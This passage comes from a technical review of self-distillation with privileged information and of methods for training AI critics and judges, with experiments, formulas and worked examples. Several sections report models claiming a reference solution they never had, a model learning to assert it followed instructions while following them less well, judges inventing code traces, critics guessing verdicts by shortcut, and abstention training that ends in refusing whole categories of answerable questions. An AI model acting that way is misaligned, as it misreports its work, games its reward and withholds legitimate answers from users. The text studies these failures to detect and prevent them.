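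The guided solutions were also only about a sixth as long as the unaided ones, so they left out calculations as well as doubts, and a student that copies them learns to skip steps it needs.

Privileged self-distillation did similar damage, even though the student wrote its own attempts. AIME 2024 scores fell by a relative 41% for the DeepSeek model, 46% for Qwen3-1.7B and 12% for Qwen3-8B with thinking on. GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's score slightly. The losses were smaller when the teacher saw only the final write-up, and larger when the teacher's weights slowly followed the student's. Kim and colleagues suggest that in the latter case, a more confident student makes the teacher more confident, which makes the student more confident still.

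One published pair of answers shows how a student can lose the habit of rechecking a problem's conditions. The problem was to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the columns add up to 99. The model trained with GRPO kept returning to the conditions and found the correct answer, 45. The self-distilled model worked out that the two digits in each column must add up to 9, but it never went back to the condition that the digits in the top row must add up to 8. It counted ten choices for each column and answered 1,000.

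Kim and colleagues argue that the damage depends on how varied the problems are. Earlier work found that self-distillation beat GRPO on a set of chemistry questions and produced shorter answers, but the set has only six types of problem. They therefore varied the number of mathematics problems in training, using Qwen3-8B with thinking off. With 128 problems or fewer, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems and shortened the answers by up to a factor of eight. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. On competition questions outside the training set, the students trained on the fewest problems lost the most.

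They also tested whether suppressing doubt is harmful in itself, by running GRPO with a penalty on the ten words. The DeepSeek model's answers became shorter and less accurate, though accuracy fell less than under self-distillation. This is the best evidence that losing these words causes part of the damage. But the penalty covered "check" and applied even in correct solutions, so it may have discouraged the model from checking its work as well as from expressing doubt.

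In a companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed expressed doubt without an informed teacher. They told each model to solve problems without expressing doubt, then fine-tuned it on 800 of its correct solutions. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek thinking model fell from 80.0% to 43.3% on AIME 2024, and four other models also lost accuracy.

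On the 30 questions, the large model fell from 24 correct answers to 13, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model fell from 5 to 3. Robert and Qader warn that two runs of the same model on such a test can differ by as much as 15 points. The large model's 37-point drop is well beyond that, but the smaller drop could easily be noise. The experiment also lacks a control group trained on ordinary solutions, although training on unaided solutions did little harm to a similar model in the other paper.

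### Losses when models have room to think

Kaur and colleagues tested five thinking models from two families on three competitions with 30 problems each, averaging 16 attempts per problem. All five scored lower after privileged self-distillation with full solutions. Qwen3-1.7B had the largest relative drop, 17% (from 37.2% to 30.8%), while a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model fell only from 61.2% to 60.4%. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), by an overlapping team, reports losses of 8.3 to 10.8 points for Qwen3-4B on the same competitions. Those losses largely disappeared when the student practised with thinking off.

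The drop seems to come from the teacher seeing the solution rather than from distillation itself. Qwen3-1.7B improved from 37.2% to 39.2% when Qwen3-8B taught it without seeing solutions, but fell to 35.0% when the same teacher could see them. Training attempts stopped at 4,096 tokens in both cases, so their short length can't explain the difference.

The damage also depends on how many tokens the student may use during the test. Self-distilled models did about as well as the originals or better with a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but no better and often worse with 32,000 or more. A model that has learned to finish quickly is less likely to run out of tokens when the limit is low, but it gains less from extra time to find its mistakes.

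These students expressed doubt only a little less often in their reasoning. Per 1,000 tokens, verification words such as "check" fell by 17%, hedging words by about 4% and backtracking words by about 2%. The reasoning also became roughly 20% shorter at the longest limit, which removed more expressions of doubt than the drop in frequency did. Kaur and colleagues say their measurements do not establish what caused the loss of accuracy.

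### Which hidden information does most harm

Robert and Qader rank kinds of privileged information by how much each presupposes the solution. They consider the final answer the riskiest, followed by a worked solution, the full reasoning, a plan, a rubric and, at the safe end, feedback on errors or a record of a strong model's actions. They say the ranking is only partially supported.

The top of the ranking conflicts with the experiments on thinking models. Kaur and colleagues found that teachers who saw only the final answer changed their students little, while teachers who saw full solutions did more harm. Kim and colleagues' measurements agree. Robert and Qader support their ranking with an experiment in which showing the teacher the final answer lowered a student's score from 63.0 to 59.5. But that experiment used a strong model to teach a weaker one, and they acknowledge that the answer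 does little harm when a model teaches itself.

The order may also depend on whether the student writes solutions or critiques. Knowing that the answer is 14 determines the last line of a solution but little of what comes before it, so it changes few of a solver's tokens. For a critic, knowing the answer can be enough to determine the verdict. Giving the teacher the final answer could therefore be fairly harmless when the student is a solver but risky when it is a critic.

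### Similar gains without the right solution

Other experiments suggest that students may learn very little from the hidden solution. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with thinking off and varied what its teacher saw: the correct solution, the solution to a different problem, or nothing. Each column below averages four tests.

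| Teacher | Trained on mathematics | Trained on science |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 35.6 | 52.8 |
| Thinking off, correct solution | 59.5 | 53.3 |
| Thinking off, another problem's solution | 67.6 | 53.7 |
| Thinking on, correct solution | 59.4 | 60.7 |
| Thinking on, no solution | 60.3 | 60.8 |

In mathematics, giving the teacher a solution to a different problem worked better than giving it the correct solution, and a thinking teacher did about as well with no solution. According to Shrestha and Tessier, Ichihara and colleagues also found that a solution to another problem could preserve or improve performance.

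One explanation is that the solution mainly prompts the model to reason in a style it already has. Comparing these scores with those of Kaur and colleagues gives this some support. On the three competitions that both papers use, untrained Qwen3-8B averages 19% with thinking off and 64% with thinking on. After training with another problem's solution, it averages 59% with thinking off. The student may therefore have learned to do with thinking off much of what it could already do with thinking on.

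Shrestha and Tessier are more cautious. The student's predictions moved towards those of the thinking model, but they also moved towards those it made when given an unrelated problem. The similarity therefore can't show that recovering the thinking style caused the gains.

Showing the teacher the right solution sometimes helps the student. With a thinking teacher, it helped the 4-billion and 1.7-billion-parameter students on several mathematics competitions, but it hurt the smaller student on science. Each condition had only one training run, and all the models were from the Qwen3 family. Robert and Qader note that even a random training signal can raise scores on Qwen models, but not on Llama or OLMo.

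Kim and colleagues got a conflicting result that remains unexplained. Like Shrestha and Tessier, they trained Qwen3-8B with thinking off, using a teacher that also had thinking off and could see a correct solution. Their student's score on AIME 2024 fell from 25% to 23%, while Shrestha and Tessier's student rose from 25% to 67%. The two projects used different losses, took their solutions from different sources and updated different numbers of weights, and neither isolated which of these differences matters.

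Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on short attempts written with thinking off, then tested it with thinking on. A teacher with thinking on saw one of six versions of each solution, from the bare answer to the full reasoning. On similar new problems, the student gained 1.8 points when the teacher saw no solution and 1.7 when the teacher saw another problem's answer. It gained 2.4 points when the teacher saw either the correct answer or the full reasoning, and 3.1 when the teacher saw a polished solution. The polished solution's advantage over no solution was no longer statistically significant after correction for six comparisons.

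The gains were largest on problems that the untrained student had failed in four attempts with thinking off but usually solved with thinking on, which again suggests that training made an existing ability easier to use. In SmolLM3-3B, a non-Qwen model, the full reasoning did add 2 points over no solution halfway through training, but by the end every tested version of that student was worse than the untrained model.

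When Zhang and colleagues had the students practise on long attempts with thinking on, the students got worse instead of better, as in Kaur and colleagues' experiments. But in Qwen the teacher lowered the probability of words like "wait" whether thinking was on or off, so that pressure alone can't explain why one kind of practice helped and the other hurt. Weakening the training signal at those words also barely changed how often students used them. A student that practises with thinking off may express little doubt to begin with and still have a better style of reasoning to learn, while a student that already thinks at length can lose habits it depends on.

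### Whether students memorise hidden answers

Yang and colleagues proposed that self-distillation eventually makes a student's weights encode accidental associations between problems and their hidden solutions. If another problem's solution produces the same gain as the right one, the gain can't come from learning the right answers. The student might still memorise answers, but the controls wouldn't detect this because they measure accuracy on new problems, where memorised answers don't help.

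Shrestha and Tessier's students also had little chance to memorise anything. They trained for 300 steps of 32 attempts, or 9,600 attempts, on sets of 10,000 problems, so a student would have seen most problems about once. Kim and colleagues' runs on small sets repeated the same problems many times. Their high training scores, short answers and poor results elsewhere are what we would expect if the student had memorised the problems, but also if it had stopped checking because it no longer needed to on familiar ones.

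A student can also learn to write as though it had a solution without memorising any particular one. The model that Yang and colleagues found citing a "reference solution" had learned this habit, and a teacher with the wrong solution could teach it just as well. The controls are therefore evidence against memorised answers as the explanation for better scores, but they don't show whether students learn to claim knowledge they don't have.

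Penaloza and colleagues looked for such effects by measuring leakage, the appearance of privileged information in the model's text. Leakage rose in the informed teacher but hardly at all in the student. Their training rewards success as well as imitation, and a student seldom succeeds by relying on information it doesn't have, so the result may not hold for imitation alone. Low leakage also doesn't mean the student still expresses doubt, since it can stop writing "wait" without ever mentioning a solution.

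### A critic that has to say "I cannot tell"

"Wait" usually makes a solver recheck its work, while "I cannot tell" is a critic's conclusion. In the companion paper, Kim and colleagues found that only 24% of the corrections that began with unprompted doubt in four thinking models occurred where the reasoning was wrong. Such doubts are poor estimates of the chance of error, but they can still be useful. When Kim and colleagues inserted phrases such as "Wait, is that correct?" into failed attempts by other models, the models recovered the right answer in around 15% of cases, although the phrases did not identify the mistake.

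A critic that thinks at length before giving its verdict would probably also lose the habit of rechecking its work. It can make mistakes in its own calculations, and an informed teacher would discourage it from rechecking those calculations. The loss would be smaller for a critic that writes only a short critique, because it does less rechecking to begin with.

Training on an informed teacher's critiques is more likely to remove "I cannot tell" than "wait", because a teacher given the verdict has no reason to write "I cannot tell". Suppose an untrained critic declines to give a verdict on 15% of solutions and its informed teacher declines on 1%. If the critic learns to imitate the teacher perfectly, it will also decline on only 1%, even on a set of solutions where it can only guess. If the developer keeps only critiques whose verdict matches the label, the training data will lose that 1%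 too, since "I cannot tell" matches neither "right" nor "wrong".

The critic's probabilities could still be calibrated, as they were in the earlier worked example. The solver experiments don't settle this. Kim and colleagues found that self-distillation lowered the DeepSeek model's average uncertainty about the next token from 0.378 to 0.248, but they did not compare its confidence with how often it was right. Privileged information also doesn't always reduce uncertainty. When Hong and colleagues trained a judge, seeing an annotator's reason sometimes made its teacher less sure which criterion to name.

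The results with swapped solutions are the least likely to carry over to critics. A solver can pick up a useful style of reasoning from a teacher that sees the solution to another problem. A critic's teacher in the same position would compare the candidate answer with an unrelated one, find that they almost always differ, and push the critic to reject correct work.

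## Training methods that keep a critic's targets within its reach

A developer can avoid the imitation gap by hiding the answer from the teacher as well. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* calls this label-blind distillation and uses it to train ReVeR, a judge that scores one reply at a time against a rubric. The teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes each rubric after reading only the user's request. It then judges the preferred and rejected replies separately, without being told which is which. Only afterwards does a program use the dataset's preference label, keeping the example if the preferred reply scored higher. About 73% of 41,388 examples passed.

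ReVeR imitates only text whose writer had the same information as ReVeR. The filter can still keep lucky guesses, but fewer than it would if the teacher had made several attempts at each example, as Gemini did for the critic of research ideas.

Label-blind distillation requires a teacher that can judge the work without hidden answers, and developers often use hidden answers because they have no such teacher. Several other methods still show the teacher these answers but change what the student has to match.

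### Changing the target

*K-OPSD* (Bai, Chionna and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer questions about architectural drawings. The model tries each question eight times, and an automatic verifier scores its reasoning and answers. If all eight attempts fail, the model tries again with a hint that contains the correct answer and a teacher's reasoning. If the new attempt passes the same verifier and a test for copying from the hint, it is added to the training set with the hint removed.

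The verifier still has the correct answer during this second check, and the model never has to reach the answer again without the hint. In one question, the model has to count the labelled access blocks around a ring-shaped building, and the answer is nine. A model that has read the hint can write that it counted nine blocks. This matches the drawing, so a verifier could accept it even if the model can't count them. The final check in Tang and colleagues' SCRIT was stricter in this respect, because the checking model did not have the reference solution.

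The experiments don't test the hinted attempts separately. Adding the verifier raised the 2-billion-parameter model's score from 0.588 to 0.676 on the main test, but lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's from 0.760 to 0.736. Replacing the distillation loss with ordinary supervised fine-tuning then raised the larger model's score to 0.811. The two test sets have only 42 and 40 questions, and all the models answered questions rather than writing critiques.

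Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, reduces what the teacher contributes from the end of the solution. The method, AR-OPD (anchored residual on-policy distillation), runs the teacher twice on each student attempt. One copy sees the first half of the reference solution without the final answer, and the other sees all of it. The target for each possible next token $v$ is

$$\log q_\lambda(v)=\log q_{\text{part}}(v)+\lambda\big(\log q_{\text{full}}(v)-\log q_{\text{part}}(v)\big)-C,$$

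where $q_{\text{part}}$ and $q_{\text{full}}$ are the two copies' probabilities and $C$ makes the result sum to one. At $\lambda=0$ the student imitates the partly informed teacher, and at $\lambda=1$ the fully informed one.

Suppose a critic is about to review the earlier solution that differentiated $3x^2+2x-5$ as $3x+2$ and answered 8. It could start a calculation with "Differentiating" or begin with its verdict, "Wrong". The partly informed teacher gives these words 80% and 10%, with 10% for a third word. The fully informed teacher, which knows that the answer is 14, gives them 30%, 65% and 5%. With $\lambda=0.6$, the unscaled targets are

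$$0.8^{0.4}\times 0.3^{0.6}\approx 0.444,\qquad 0.1^{0.4}\times 0.65^{0.6}\approx 0.307,\qquad 0.1^{0.4}\times 0.05^{0.6}\approx 0.066.$$

Dividing by their sum gives 54% for "Differentiating", 38% for "Wrong" and 8% for the third word. Training on these percentages gives the critic more encouragement to calculate before it calls something wrong.

Zhang found that the second half of a solution added little useful information. The partly informed teacher's preferences distinguished right attempts from wrong ones almost as well as the fully informed teacher's (0.766 against 0.779, where 0.5 is chance). The student also took fewer shortcuts, such as appealing to a reference solution it didn't have, with an average of 7.5 across 21 checkpoints under AR-OPD and 13.0 under the fully informed teacher.

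The evidence on accuracy is weaker. AR-OPD averaged 70.3 on seven tests of mathematics, code, science and medicine, compared with 67.9 for the fully informed teacher. But its two mathematics scores match the best results from a sweep over $\lambda$, each at a different setting. At the default of 0.6, the model scored 71.6 on MATH500, slightly below its 71.8 at $\lambda=1$. All the tests used one 7-billion-parameter model as a solver. For a critic, half a solution can also reveal the verdict, as in the derivative example, where the reference's first line already contradicts the candidate's.

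Shen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Purified OPSD*, try to subtract the part of the teacher's advice that comes from the solution alone. They run the model a third time with the reference solution but without the problem. In its basic form, the target is

$$P(v)\propto P_0(v)\,\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)},$$

where $P_0$ comes from the original model with only the problem, $\pi_T$ from the teacher with both, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from the model with only the solution. If the solution alone makes a word likely, the division cancels that effect.

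Tests of the method used four thinking models and two training sets. The method raised average scores on three mathematics competitions by 1.5 to 4.2 points over the untrained models, while ordinary self-distillation changed them by −2.3 to +0.5 points. These scores come from the best of four checkpoints, which favours both kinds of training over the untrained models, but ordinary self-distillation still gained almost nothing.

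The method also kept expressions of doubt near their original level. Ordinary self-distillation reduced Qwen3-8B's count of such words on a competition test from 73,000 to 40,000, but raised a DeepSeek model's count from 71,000 to 115,000, almost entirely because the model wrote "wait" more often. The DeepSeek result suggests that informed teachers do not always suppress doubt.

Purified OPSD has been used only on solvers, and its effect on a critic would depend on what the teacher sees. If the teacher's prompt states that the candidate is wrong, a model given only that statement would also expect the word "Wrong", so the division would remove much of the hint. If the prompt instead contains a reference solution ending in 14 and the candidate answered 8, a model that sees only the solution can't know that the answers differ. Its probability for "Wrong" may then be about the same as the unaided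 critic's. In that case $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancels $P_0$, and the target is the informed teacher's distribution. That target would still rely on comparing the two answers, a shortcut that a critic without the reference answer can't take.

DemoPSD, by Li and colleagues, trains the student to follow the teacher less where the two disagree. The target is proportional to $\pi_T^{1-\alpha}\pi_S^{\alpha}$, where $\pi_S$ is the student's distribution and $\alpha$ grows with the disagreement, up to 0.15. The correction is mild, because if the student in the example above starts with the same 80%, 10% and 10% as the partly informed teacher, even the largest allowed $\alpha$ lowers the target for "Wrong" only from 65% to 55%. In training, $\alpha$ averaged between 0.03 and 0.06.

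Even so, the method clearly improved scores on unfamiliar questions. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice science questions. With their method, it averaged 65.1 on similar questions, compared with 63.4 with ordinary self-distillation. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 54.4, compared with 46.5. But they tuned the sensitivity to disagreement separately for each subject, and one of the two settings they report for biology gave no improvement on the similar questions.

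Disagreement between teacher and critic is an imperfect sign that a target is out of the critic's reach. If a critic approves a faulty step it could have checked, an informed teacher will disagree strongly, and DemoPSD will weaken the correction even though the critic could learn from it. ADVISOR, the method from robotics, avoids some of this problem by comparing the teacher with a model trained to imitate the teacher as well as possible. DemoPSD has also been applied only to solvers.

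*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) uses reward to decide how much to rely on the teacher, weighting the teacher's advice by its estimated advantage. With Qwen3-1.7B as the solver, the method scored 35.0% on AIME 2024, 12.7 points above GRPO and 19.4 above ordinary self-distillation.

### Rewarding the verdict

Training a critic with an outcome reward requires no target text. The average reward for critique $c$ on input $x$ is $\mathbb{E}_{z\mid x}[r(c,z)]$, which depends only on $x$ and $c$ because the hidden fact $z$ is averaged out. The critic can therefore maximize this average without knowing $z$, and training does not push it to write sentences that only a writer who knew $z$ could support.

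With the same reward, GRPO reinforces critiques that reach the correct verdict for a bad reason, such as rejecting the derivative solution only because it is short. Training data with many short, correct solutions would discourage this shortcut, but the critic could still find others.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) first trained critics by rewarding them when another model used their critiques to produce a correct answer, as CTRL does. Depending on the reward formula, the critic became either too reluctant or too eager to object, and its verdicts improved on right solutions or on wrong ones, but not on both.

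Their method trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward of 1 if its verdict on the original solution is correct and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns a reward for a successful revision plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for moving far from the first-stage critic. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter critic on MATH and on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. Before revision, the solver was right 36.9% of the time on MATH and 50.0% on AQuA.

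| Training | MATH verdicts | MATH after revision | AQuA verdicts | AQuA after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 66.5 | 44.2 | 62.0 | 46.5 |
| CTRL | 69.3 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 53.5 |
| First stage only | 78.7 | 45.9 | 68.2 | 54.7 |
| Both stages, second without verdict reward or penalty | 77.7 | 47.3 | 61.6 | 53.5 |
| Both stages in full | 82.8 | 48.6 | 69.9 | 56.7 |

The fine-tuned critic was barely more accurate on MATH than a critic that rejected every solution, which would be right 63.1% of the time. Directly rewarding correct verdicts raised its accuracy well above that. The second stage needs the verdict reward and the penalty, since verdict accuracy on AQuA fell by 6.6 points without them.

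The critiques seem to have become more useful too. When Xi and colleagues told each system which solutions were wrong, so the critic's verdict no longer mattered, their critics still led to more correct revisions than the others. But the critic also marks every step as right or wrong, and neither reward checks those marks. A critique that blames the wrong step can still lead to a successful revision by suggesting a new approach.

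Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, rewarded models only for judging their own solutions. Each training batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model could not gain by always giving the more common verdict. It could still gain by giving the more common verdict for a particular kind of solution, if right and wrong solutions of that kind were unequal in number. The researchers then had the models judge solutions written by a DeepSeek model.

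| Model | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to judge helped all three models, while training to solve substantially helped only the largest. The improvement in judging carried over to another model's work, so the models hadn't merely learned to recognise their own mistakes. They also solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and the largest used only about a quarter as many tokens. This suggests that they learned to check solutions rather than only to reject short or untidy ones, but the evidence is weak because almost any reward can improve Qwen models at mathematics.

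Chen, Wang and colleagues also left out every problem on which all the model's attempts were wrong, because they considered these too hard to learn much from. But a model is most likely to approve its own mistakes on these problems, so the critic gets no practice where its judgement is probably worst.

ReVeR shows that rewarding correct verdicts can make a real judge's reasons worse. After distillation, *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* rewarded the rubric writer whenever its rubric led the judge to the preferred reply. The judge chose more accurately, but the rubrics became less similar to those of experts. One way to limit this is to reward each judgement separately, as STEP-GRM does with a model that sees one criterion at a time.

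### An informed value function

A single reward at the end gives little guidance about which words earned it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VASPO*, use the reference solution to spread the credit more precisely. Their value function reads the solution and the student's unfinished attempt, and predicts whether the student will succeed without the solution. The credit for the next token is

$$A_t=G-V(h_t,z),$$

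where $G$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, $h_t$ is the attempt so far, $z$ is the reference solution and $V$ is the prediction.

Suppose a critic has a 50% chance of reaching the right verdict on the derivative solution. It then writes that $3x^2$ differentiates to $6x$, which raises its chance to 90%. If the verdict turns out to be right, the words of that calculation get a credit of about 0.5 and the words after it get only 0.1. If the critic had instead opened with a lucky "Wrong", that guess would get the credit of 0.5 and the reasons after it would get almost none, because an informed value function would already put the chance of a right verdict near 100%. A developer using this method to train critics would therefore want the verdict to come last.

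Besides its value function, VASPO uses an informed teacher, a copy of the model whose probabilities are compared with the student's. This comparison can raise or lower some positive credits by up to 20%. The adjustment can't turn a penalty into a reward, but it still passes on some of the teacher's preferences. On six mathematics tests, VASPO beat PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm with an ordinary value function, by 2.6 points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 1.8 for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Ordinary self-distillation lowered both models' scores. Wu and colleagues trained only solvers, not critics.

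### Letting the critic get the evidence

If the teacher's advantage is something the critic could look up or measure, a developer can train the critic to do so. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) study this in *Look Before You LEAP*, using models that answer questions about images. The student sees the whole image, while the teacher sees an enlarged crop of the relevant area, such as a distant sign. The student could get the same crop with its own zoom tool. In the training set, the relevant area takes up a median of 1.1% of the student's visual input and 68% of the teacher's. The crop alone raises the untrained model's accuracy from 50.6% to 77.2%.

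Students that imitated such teachers learned to answer as if they had zoomed in. Dai and colleagues tested four published 4-billion-parameter students, which said "yes" to false claims about images 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the original model they were trained from. The original model used its zoom tool on every question, but the students used it on only 7% to 59% of questions. When forced to zoom, they could still find the right area.

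Adjusting the target made this worse. Dai and colleagues trained one student on the crop teacher's probabilities and another on a target that subtracts what the teacher would predict from a blank image. The first student used the zoom tool on 48% of questions, and the second used it on 13%. The subtraction resembles the one in Purified OPSD, and neither kind of target includes examples of looking.

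They therefore separate three decisions and train each with its own signal:

- **When to look.** The student answers each question several times without zooming. Training makes it more likely to zoom on questions where those answers are often wrong.
- **Where to look.** The student chooses an area and earns a reward for its overlap with the teacher's crop.
- **What to conclude.** The student imitates the informed teacher's answer.

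This teacher, like the one in the lighthouse task, never has to search, so imitating it can teach the student only the conclusion. Dai and colleagues don't reward the choice of area based on the final answer, because the student still sees the whole image and could answer correctly after zooming in on the wrong place.

The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 82.24% on six tests when trained with LEAP, compared with 76.75% when trained with ordinary imitation. The LEAP-trained model used the zoom tool on 87% of questions and agreed with fewer false claims than the four published models did. Zooming alone doesn't explain the improvement, because adding a zoom step to the model trained with ordinary imitation lowered its accuracy. LEAP requires a box around the evidence in every training image, which many datasets lack.

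No one has used LEAP to train a critic, but it would suit code review. Trainers could use the errors the critic makes when it only reads the code to identify when it should run a test, and a known failing input to choose which test. The informed teacher could then demonstrate how to interpret the result. The method would not help the critic learn an annotator's private reason, because no tool can retrieve it.

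ReVeR lets its judge write and run short Python programs to check criteria such as word counts, forbidden terms and arithmetic. The judge decides which criteria need a program, and it may cite only results that a program has returned. The teacher ran programs in 59% of the training examples.

The judge learns to write the programs and to draw conclusions from their output, but it doesn't learn to predict the output itself. If it did, it might learn to make up a plausible word count and then treat it as a measurement, which is the kind of self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described.

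ReVeR, which has 4 billion parameters, chose the preferred reply more often on average than 8-billion-parameter judges that compare two replies by reading them. Its lead was clearest on instruction-following tests, where programs can check the most. The comparison doesn't isolate the tool's effect, because ReVeR also writes its rubrics differently. ReVeR still has to rely on reading for criteria such as relevance or the quality of an argument.

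In the same paper, the most accurate of the comparison judges, which did not check responses, supplied the reward for training another model. That model learned to assert that it had followed the instructions, but it followed them less well than before training.

### Rewarding "I cannot tell"

If a critic can't settle a question by reading or using a tool, it needs an incentive to withhold its verdict. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right.

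A critic with two possible verdicts would need a reward above 0.5 for abstaining, because the likelier verdict is right at least half of the time. If the reward for abstaining is 0.8, the critic should give a verdict only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. In the earlier set of look-alike solutions, 70% of which were wrong, it would earn 0.7 on average by calling them all wrong and 0.8 by abstaining. ReVeR doesn't allow abstaining on a strict requirement, because the judge has to score insufficient evidence as a failure.

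Yue and Vance ran 814 training runs with different graders and examined what the models had learned about new questions. They compared each trained model with a simple rule for the untrained one: sample 32 answers and abstain where they disagreed most. Models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule. Those trained with a much stronger model as the grader scored 0.3 points above it, a difference that could be due to chance. The graders' knowledge led to only about one additional corrected answer per hundred new questions.

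The training did let a model express in a single answer the uncertainty that had previously shown up only across 32 answers, but this didn't require an answer key. Yue and Vance also rewarded models for giving the majority answer among samples they had produced before the training, and for abstaining when those samples were split. On average, these models scored within 0.2 points of those trained with the key. A critic's developer could use the split among repeated verdicts to teach it when to abstain, although a mistake repeated across the verdicts would still be treated as certainty.

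An answer key might help a critic more than it helps a model answering from memory, because the critic has work to examine and can learn a better way to check it. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured gains of 5 to 17 points in judging another model's solutions, which suggests that critics can learn to check better.

Abstention training has its own risks. On one dataset, four of the six runs with the answer key ended with a model that said "I don't know" to every question. Grading errors can also lead a model to refuse almost a whole category of questions. One strict grader rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers that a Llama model gave about capitals of former states, including Rome for the Roman Republic. The model then refused 98% of new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model answered 94% of the refused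 questions correctly.

Those 12 answers came from a training set of 750 questions. In a further experiment, Yue and Vance changed only the grades on those 12, which raised the refusal rate for former capitals from 5% to 90%. A faulty answer checker that rejects correct solutions in an unusual format could similarly affect a critic's judgments of every solution in that format. The loss did not show in the models' overall accuracy or abstention rate, so a developer would have to test each kind of work separately to find it.

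## Tests that separate checking from imitation

Developers usually judge a critic by how often its verdicts are right, but a critic can score well just by learning which kinds of solutions tend to be wrong. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are wrong, and each wrong solution has one error, which is equally likely to be in any of five steps. Sixty of the 100 solutions are short, and 57 of those are wrong. The table compares a critic that rejects every solution, one that rejects only the short ones, and one that redoes the work. The critic that redoes the work finds 54 of the 70 errors and never rejects a right solution. The other two guess at random which step is wrong.

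| Critic | Right verdicts | Errors located | Rejections dropped once someone fixes the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 70% | 14 | 0 |
| Rejects short solutions | 84% | 11 | 0 |
| Redoes the work | 84% | 54 | 54 |

The critic that rejects short solutions reads none of the steps, yet it is as accurate as the one that redoes the work. If the test had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the critic that rejects everything would drop to 50%, but the other two would still score 86% and 89%.

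In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics critic on critiques from a teacher that could see the correct solution, then rewarded the critic for correct verdicts. When most of the training solutions were wrong, the critic tended to reject everything, the simplest of these shortcuts. They therefore balanced the training set, which removes the incentive to reject everything but not the incentive to reject whatever looks like a typical wrong solution. Scoring a judge on each criterion separately, as in STEP-GRM, has the same limitation, because a judge can guess those smaller verdicts too.

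### Reading how the verdict was reached

Another approach is to read the critic's text for signs that it worked through the problem. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did this with judges of programming and logic problems. In their debates, one model proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. For comparison, they also had the judges decide from only the proposer's answer and defence.

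Claude Opus then reviewed the judges' explanations and sorted the reasoning into four kinds:

- **Verification:** the judge does its own work, such as tracing the code or constructing a counterexample.
- **Shortcut:** the judge repeats or defers to what another model claimed.
- **Frame inheritance:** the judge accepts the proposer's rule and checks the answer only against that rule.
- **Rationalisation:** the judge constructs an argument for a wrong verdict.

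The table shows how often each judge was wrong, and how many of its correct verdicts involved verification.

| Judge | Wrong, no critic | Wrong, with critic | Verified, no critic | Verified, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 19.5% | 12.1% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 19.2% | 8.3% | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 (logic) | 30.3% | 19.3% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B (code) | 18.1% | 16.9% | 82% | 31% |
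| Qwen3-4B (code) | 23.6% | 22.4% | 67% | 53% |

Adding a critic barely changed gpt-oss-20B's error rate, but the share of its correct verdicts that involved verification fell from 82% to 31%. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this drop. The reviewer also called 30% to 75% of Qwen3-4B's correct rejections "lucky", depending on the format, because the model hadn't done the work needed to justify them.

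But judges and critics can invent text that looks like verification. In one case, a critic pointed to the input 0, for which the program printed 4 instead of the correct 1. The gpt-oss judge replied with a table of test results in which the program handled 0 as a special case and printed 1, but the program had no such special case. When critics rejected correct programs, 65% to 85% of their objections likewise rested on a false trace of the code.

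The classification is also only as accurate as the reviewer, a single language model whose labels no human had checked. Elasky and colleagues therefore trust the large differences between judges more than the exact rates. To find out what a verdict depends on, a tester has to change something and see whether the verdict changes.

### Correcting the decisive step

In a matched-pair test, the tester copies a faulty solution, correcting only the error and whatever follows from it. The critic reviews the two versions separately, and passes only if it rejects the faulty one and approves the corrected one. For the derivative problem, the faulty version would have $f'(x)=3x+2$ and the answer 8, and the corrected version would have $f'(x)=6x+2$ and the answer 14.

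A critic that checks the derivative should pass. A critic that responds to features both versions share, such as length or style, has the same probability $q$ of rejecting either one, so it passes with probability

$$q(1-q)\le 0.25.$$

Scoring the critics in the first worked example on matched pairs reverses their ranking. The critic trained with forward KL would pass 21% of pairs, and the one trained with reverse KL would pass 14%. The critic trained with outcome reward was the most accurate, but it would pass none because it always makes the more common guess and so never changes its verdict.

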